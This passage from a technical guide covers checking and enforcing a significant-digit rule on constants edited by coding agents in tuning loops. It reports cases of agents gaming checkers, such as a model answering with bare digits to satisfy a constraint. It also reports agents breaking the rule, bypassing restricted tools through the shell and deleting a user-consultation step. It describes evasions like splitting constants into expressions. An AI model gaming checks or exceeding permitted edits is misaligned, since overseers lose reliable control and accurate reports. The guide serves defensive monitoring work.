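Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. These intervals come from the measured decline and mark roughly where compliance with the bullet-point ban had fallen to 50%. On that schedule, an agent could break the rule about half the time just before each reminder. A digit rule takes only a sentence or two, so the harness could add it to every round.

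### Rule files, fresh sessions and cleaner histories

A rules file keeps the rules' wording intact through compaction, but none of the experiments here measured how much reloading it improves adherence. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and collect the standing instructions in a separate list. The harness then attached the list to each summary.

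The extracted list kept more than 90% of the instructions. In a test where the model chose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it, the list raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. This was almost as good as attaching the original instruction, which gave 94% to 98%. A user with only one rule about digits can skip the extraction and put the rule in the file themselves.

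The harness should load the file automatically. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores don't measure whether the agents recovered any lost rules, but they give little reason to rely on an agent to look up what it needs.

Starting a fresh session also removes the accumulated text. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors in models without reasoning. But a new agent in an optimisation loop still reads the current file and usually the log, so it can copy violations from those. Fresh sessions did not prevent the damage in DELEGATE-52 either. A new agent also lacks any details of failed attempts that the log omits, so it may repeat those attempts.

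Another option is to remove only the bad examples. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* cites experiments in which leaving out the model's own earlier replies recovered much of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that cleaning up the context only partly helped, and that neither outside feedback nor successful self-checks removed the effect of failed attempts.

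But most earlier replies may do no harm. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed 150 real conversations and judged that the model had relied too heavily on its earlier replies in about 14% of turns. Deleting all earlier replies would therefore discard a lot of useful history to remove a few bad examples.

In a tuning session, the harness could restore the old constant after a violation and delete the attempt and its score from the agent's log, while keeping a full record for the user. This would remove the example of a violation and the evidence that it improved the score. But the agent might propose the same edit again, because its log would not show that the edit had broken the rule. The harness could leave a note such as "learning rate edit rejected: more than one significant digit" to warn the agent without repeating the forbidden value or its score.

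## Checking compliance automatically

A harness must detect a violation before it can restore the constant. For a digit rule, a short program can detect violations by comparing two versions of the file. Nobody appears to have published such a checker, so the one below is a worked design. The evidence on how well checkers work comes from other rules, including word limits, numeric limits in research plans and instructions for coding agents.

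### Building the checker

The checker first has to find the numbers in the file. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a file using syntax trees, which represent the structure of code and so separate numbers from names and comments. An old value in a comment is then not counted as a constant. The code has to parse, but the checker doesn't need to run it.

The checker then has to pair each constant with its earlier version. Line numbers don't work, because adding a line moves every line below it. Names work better, but agents change those too. In Prime Intellect's August runs, one agent rewrote part of the training script so that it took its settings from a list, with entries such as lr_muon=0.035. A checker that pairs by name could report a renamed constant as one deleted and one new. The simplest solution is to put all ten constants in a settings file under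 fixed names and have the training script load them.

Next, the checker converts each number to an exact decimal directly from the text in the file. If it started from Python's stored value of 0.3, binary rounding would give it 0.29999… and a leading digit of 2.

The checker can now split every number into its sign, its leading digit d, that digit's place k and the remainder r, and apply the chosen reading:

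```
split(x):
    k = place of the first non-zero digit of |x|
    d = that digit
    return sign of x, k, |x| - d * 10^k        # sign, k, r

verdict(old, new, reading):
    if old and new have the same text or value: return "unchanged"
    if new is missing or zero:                  return "convention"
    if new is not a plain number:               return "violation"
    sign, k, r = split(new)
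    if reading is "value":
        return "pass" if r = 0, otherwise "violation"
    if old is missing or zero:                  return "convention"
    return "pass" if split(old) = split(new), otherwise "violation"

for each name in either version of the file:
    report name, old, new, verdict(old, new, reading)
```

The table shows the result for nine edits. "Convention" means the rule doesn't settle the case, so the user has to decide it before the run.

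| Edit | What differs | Value reading | Edit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 → 0.0475 | d only | violation | pass |
| 0.0375 → 0.04 | d and r | pass | violation |
| 0.09 → 0.1 | d and k | pass | violation |
| 0.001 → 1e-3 | only the notation | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.03 → −0.03 | the sign | pass | violation |
| 0 → 0.05 | no old digit to compare | pass | convention |
| 0.05 → 0 | no new digit | convention | convention |
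| no constant → 0.3 | no old value | pass | convention |
| 0.03 → 0.03*1.25 | a number becomes an expression | violation | violation |

A checker that reads only the first number after the equals sign would accept the last edit, although the script would train with 0.0375. Checking each number in an expression separately isn't enough either, because 0.3/8 also equals 0.0375 and contains only numbers with one significant digit. The pseudocode therefore rejects every new expression but accepts unchanged ones already in the file, such as 2**19.

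An agent could still leave the settings file alone and multiply the learning rate by 1.25 on the line that creates the optimiser. To catch this, the training script can print the values it actually uses, and the harness can check those too. Keeping the code of every run also helps. In Prime Intellect's setup, each record attempt produced a log with the exact source code and all eight losses, so anyone can check afterwards what the agent ran.

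Checkers need testing too. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 of its checkers with human labels. One had a bug that counted a formatting line as a short title. After the fix, 18 matched the human labels exactly, and the other was too strict in 3 of 15 cases. Canaverde and colleagues tested model judges on answers that other models had written either to satisfy a constraint or to break it. The table above can be used to test a digit checker.

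### Comparing with two earlier versions

The checker should compare each edit with the version the agent started from in that round and with the original file. The first comparison shows which round introduced a violation, and the second shows whether the file satisfies the rule now.

| Round | Edit | Against the version before the edit | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0375 → 0.04 | violation | violation |
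| 13 | 0.04 → 0.05 | pass | violation |
| 20 | 0.05 → 0.0575 | violation | pass |

The agent broke the rule once, in round 12. In round 20 it restored the missing digits, which looks like a second violation if the checker compares the edit only with the previous version. An edit that fails that comparison but passes a comparison with the original is a repair, and the log should label it as one.

The original also matters under the value reading. If a file starts with 0.3825 and the agent changes it to 0.4 and then back, the last edit introduces a four-digit number. But that edit only restores the original value, so it shouldn't count as a new violation.

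When a loop discards failed edits, the checker should compare each new edit with the last version the loop kept. For example, if the agent tried 0.0575 in round 5 and the loop discarded it, the checker should compare the value in round 6 with the one from round 4.

### Adherence rates and first violations

The adherence rate per round is the share of rounds with no new violation, among those in which the agent changed a constant. If rounds in which the agent only rewrote other code were also counted, an agent that broke the rule in half of its 40 rounds with numeric edits would score 80% over 100 rounds instead of 50%.

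An estimate from one session needs a confidence interval. Kruthof used the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%. For a rate p in n trials, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If an agent obeys in 97 of 100 rounds, the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. The formula assumes independent trials, but rounds in one session are not independent, because an agent that adopts the wrong reading may repeat the same mistake every time. With several sessions, it is safer to treat each session as one unit, for example by resampling whole sessions to see how much the rate varies.

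The round in which the first violation occurs is often more informative than the number of violations. In DriftBench, Kruthof had a model list the points at which each proposal drifted, and it listed exactly three in every run under pressure. The count couldn't distinguish between these runs, so Kruthof reported the time to the first drift point instead.

Some sessions end without a violation, so their time to first violation is unknown. Leaving them out would make agents look worse than they are. The Kaplan–Meier method keeps each session in the count for as long as it ran. The estimated share of sessions still clean after round t is

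S(t) = Π (1 − vᵢ / nᵢ)

where the product runs over the rounds up to t, vᵢ is the number of sessions with their first violation in round i, and nᵢ is the number that were still running and clean just before it.

Suppose 20 sessions have a limit of 100 rounds. One has its first violation in round 12, one crashes in round 30 without a violation, two have their first violation in round 40, and one has its first in round 75. The estimated probability of completing 100 rounds without a violation is 19/20 × 16/18 × 15/16, or about 79%. Its standard error is S(t) × √( Σ vᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − vᵢ)) ), where S(t) is the estimate, nᵢ is the number of sessions still running without a violation just before round i, and vᵢ is the number that have their first violation in that round. This is about 9 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of about 61% to 97%. Twenty sessions are enough to rule out an agent that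 nearly always fails, but too few to distinguish a fairly good agent from a very good one.

### Changes made by other tools

Programs other than the agent may also edit the file. A developer's account on O'Reilly's website describes an overnight run of Karpathy's loop on a rented machine. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine and improved the validation loss by 5.9%. But experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. According to the logs, this was because a linter, a program that checks and tidies code, had been changing one learning rate, SCALAR_LR, from the agent's value of 0.5 to 0.3 after each save.

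The agent didn't notice the linter's change because it compared versions saved in Git, the version control system, and the linter made the change after the save but before the run. The experiments finished normally and gave plausible scores. The developer lost about four hours of computing time.

A digit checker would not have flagged the change from 0.5 to 0.3, because it satisfies both readings. If the linter had written 0.35 instead, a checker that read the file just before training would have attributed the linter's violation of the value reading to the agent.

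To tell the two apart, the harness needs three versions of the file: the one before the edit, the one the agent's edit should produce, and the one on disk when training starts. Differences between the first two come from the agent, and differences between the last two come from something else. The harness can detect whether the last two differ by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the hashes differ, it should stop before training. The developer planned a similar check of about three lines.

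Agents also change files through shell commands, so the harness has to log those commands too. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, checks output logs, file snapshots and recorded tool calls after each run and disqualifies runs that broke its rules.

Helper agents make this harder. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, the main agent found that the code had changed unexpectedly and suspected a helper agent working in the same folder. In later requests, it told helpers not to edit files. Giving each helper its own copy of the folder would have been more reliable.

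### Programs and model judges

For several years, researchers have used programs to check whether models follow instructions. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with rules on length, keywords and format, and IFBench, a 2025 benchmark with a wider range. Both benchmarks check single answers.

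Newer studies cover coding agents. *Harness-IF* (2026) checked each of 256 rules separately across 60 multi-turn coding tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) took instructions from real projects' context files, which tell coding agents how to work, and turned them into scripts that checked the agents' commits. This worked for most instructions that were explicit and had observable effects. The agents followed some of these instructions consistently and others almost never.

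A program can also check the order of an agent's actions. *MANTRA* (2026) uses checks that require or forbid certain tool calls, or require one call to come before another. In a tuning session, such a check could confirm that the digit checker ran after every edit and before every training run.

Rules that depend on meaning need a human or a model judge, and judges make more mistakes. Purpura and colleagues report that their judge's agreement with human experts was 0.82 on semantic and legal constraints. In a second paper, *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that two people agreed with each other on 96% of cases, while the judge agreed with one on 81% and the other on 79%. Long agent logs are even harder to judge. Do and colleagues tested three judges on whether an agent had done what the task required, and the judges agreed with human labels in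 only 68.5% to 72% of cases.

Even these figures can overstate how good a judge is, because most answers satisfy most constraints. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 constraints with human labels, of which 555 were satisfied, 65 violated and 33 partly satisfied. A judge that approved everything would be right 85.0% of the time. The study tested seven models, some both with and without reasoning, and only three of the 11 setups did better than that. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. The judges did find some violations, but they also raised false alarms, which lowered their accuracy.

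Verdicts also changed when Lee and colleagues asked the same question five times. The share of constraints with at least one change ranged from 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B. With reasoning, Haiku was right slightly more often, but 14% of its verdicts changed. A majority vote helps, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that each additional vote helps less.

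One constraint in MCJudgeBench is to avoid the letter "e", and the answer contains "tree". A one-line program catches this violation every time, and a digit rule is the same kind of constraint. A judge is more useful for finding things that nobody wrote a check for, such as a multiplier on another line.

### How 96% agreement can mean very little

DriftBench shows how hard it is to validate either method. Kruthof wrote programs to check 104 of its 234 constraints, the ones with a number that a program could look for in the proposal. For 14 of these, the program tested only one clause of the constraint. Checking the other 130 required interpreting the study's design.

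The programs and a model judge agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.16. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The programs flagged about 15 cases (0.5%) and the judge flagged about 116 (3.9%), but they both flagged only about ten of the same cases. Two raters that flagged cases at random at those rates would agree about 95.6% of the time (0.995 × 0.961 + 0.005 × 0.039), so an agreement of 96.3% is barely better than chance.

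Part of the difference arose because the judge also flagged constraints that a proposal had only stretched. When only plain violations counted, agreement was 99.4% and kappa rose to 0.37. Budget limits had the lowest agreement of any type (89.6%) but the highest kappa (0.61). So when a digit rule has few violations, the share of them that a checker finds is more informative than its overall agreement with human labels.

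The judge did worse when compared with people. On 486 constraints that both assessed, human raters found 27 violations and the judge found none. It marked 21 of the 27 as satisfied. Unlike the human raters, the judge had read the checklist at the end of each proposal, where the model usually reported that it had met the constraints. Kruthof notes that this may explain part of the gap. The human labels are imperfect too, since pairs of raters had an average kappa of only 0.46 on the constraints that programs could check.

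Kruthof's programs did not count a model's restatement of a limit as evidence that it had complied. For example, if a proposal only repeated its budget cap, the program did not treat the cap as the actual cost. A digit checker should likewise ignore any comment in the file that the constants have one significant digit.

### Responding to a failed check

The harness can respond to a violation in four main ways.

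| Response | What the harness does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report | logs the violation and continues | the loop may keep the forbidden edit |
| Retry | returns an error message and asks for a new edit | repairs only what the checker covers |
| Revert | restores the old value before training | the agent may propose the same edit again |
| Restrict | accepts only permitted values | the agent may find another way to edit the file |

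Reporting is the right choice for a study of how often a model obeys, because it interferes least with the model's behaviour. If the goal is a compliant result, the check should run before training. It takes a fraction of a second, and running it first prevents the agent from learning whether a forbidden edit would have improved the score.

The best data on retries comes from *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had to answer patients' questions from medical records in at most 75 words. A program checked each answer's length, citations and format. If an answer failed, the model retried with that answer and a description of the error. The table shows the share of answers that met all the requirements.

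| After attempt | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Final | 100% | 100% |

The 470 test answers came from only 47 questions, which the researchers ran through ten versions of the system. The word limit accounted for 94.9% of the errors on the test set. The first retry fixed only about a quarter of the failed answers, even though the message named the error. The prompt asked for 70 to 75 words, so a small miscount was enough to break the limit. A digit rule needs no counting, so a single retry may succeed more often.

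The final answers were almost the same length on average as clinicians' answers, but 3.2 school grades harder to read. The checker did not measure readability, so this difference did not trigger a retry. *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, an article about the same study, argues that 64.3% describes the model, while 100% describes the system around it. A log for a digit rule should likewise record the first and final attempts separately.

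Another response is to reword the rule. In *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, a group of agents rewrote the constraints after each round of scores from a judge. This raised the average compliance of two older models by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system kept the wording with the highest score, so some of that gain may be luck. Listing the constraints explicitly in the prompt raised compliance more, from about 82% to about 92%. Rewording a digit rule makes sense if the agent has misunderstood it, but the user should approve the new wording, because a small change can switch the rule from one reading to the other.

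### Edits that cannot break the rule

Kimi K3 wrote its own safeguard during Prime Intellect's August runs. Its function apply_edits takes a list of old and new pieces of text and replaces each old piece with the new one, but stops with an error unless the old piece occurs exactly once in the file. A second function applies such edits to a clean copy, trains the model and then restores the clean copy, even if the run reaches its time limit.

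These functions prevent edits in the wrong place and leave the rest of the file unchanged, but they don't limit the new value. For example, Kimi used apply_edits to insert its nine-digit coefficients. To enforce a digit rule, the function would also have to run the checker on the new text.

A stricter tool would construct each new value itself instead of letting the agent write it. Under the edit reading, the agent would supply only the name of a constant and a digit from 1 to 9, and the tool would calculate the new value from the old k and r. Under the value reading, the agent would supply a digit and a power of ten. Neither tool can produce a violation, even if the agent forgets the rule.

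Do and colleagues compared written rules against special editing tools in two agent frameworks, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average rate of 11 kinds of misbehaviour, such as changing code that should have stayed the same or failing to complete the task.

| Setup | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Special tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
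| Rules and tools selected for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

Written rules made little difference, and the tools helped more. But giving smolagents all the special tools at once raised the share of cases where it failed to do what the task required from 32.1% to 52.6%, because it sometimes chose the wrong tool. Selecting a few tools for each task lowered the share to 23.9%. The model is old, and a tool for changing ten constants is much simpler than these.

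In OpenHands, the agents could bypass the special tools by making changes through the ordinary file editor or the shell. A restricted tool for a digit rule therefore works only if the agent has no other way to write to the settings file. The checker should also be out of the agent's reach, as the speedrun's verification script was. The developer in the O'Reilly account had earlier asked agents to improve 15 sets of instructions, and one agent removed a step for asking the user a question. Nothing explained the step's purpose, and the agent treated it as unnecessary. An agent could remove a digit check from a training script for the same reason.

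If the agent also has to rewrite other code, the harness can combine the two methods by giving the agent a restricted tool for the constants and checking the whole script before each run. McMillan recommends using hooks, programs that the harness runs automatically before or after a tool call, to repeat a rule during long sessions. McMillan also recommends automatic checks after the work is done.

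### Passing the check without following the rule

An agent can satisfy a checker and still fail to serve the rule's purpose. In an IFBench example from Yoon and colleagues, the answer had to include exactly five numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed by replying with little more than the digits 0 to 4. Model judges gave this reply 2 out of 10 for how well it answered the question, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same question without the constraint. Among current frontier models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

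In five setups with small models, training on the checker raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27% to 45% but lowered the average quality of the answers from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues then added a bonus for answers that were about as probable, given the question alone, as the original model's own answers. With the bonus, quality was 4.6, but the share of satisfied constraints rose only to 35%.

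An agent that stops changing constants will never break a digit rule. An optimisation loop offers some protection against this because it also measures the objective, but reports of adherence should still include the number of constants the agent changed and how much the score improved.

The larger risk is that the agent gets extra precision by combining constants. For example, it could divide 0.3 by a new constant, 8, to get 0.0375. Both constants comply under the value reading, but two one-digit constants allow up to 2,916 combinations instead of 54 values, under the assumptions of the earlier calculation. The adherence rate would still be 100%, but much of the protection against overfitting would be lost. Forbidding new constants would prevent this, and so would checking the values that the training script prints.

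If the whole checker were hidden, the agent could not find out which reading of the instruction applies. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, uses public checks that let an agent confirm its interpretation, and hidden cases that prevent it from tailoring its solution to the test. It also requires the instruction to state everything the hidden cases test. For a digit rule, the agent could see the table of permitted and forbidden edits and get an error message after each violation, while the harness checks the printed values separately. The instruction should state that the rule applies to the values used in training, however the script calculates them.
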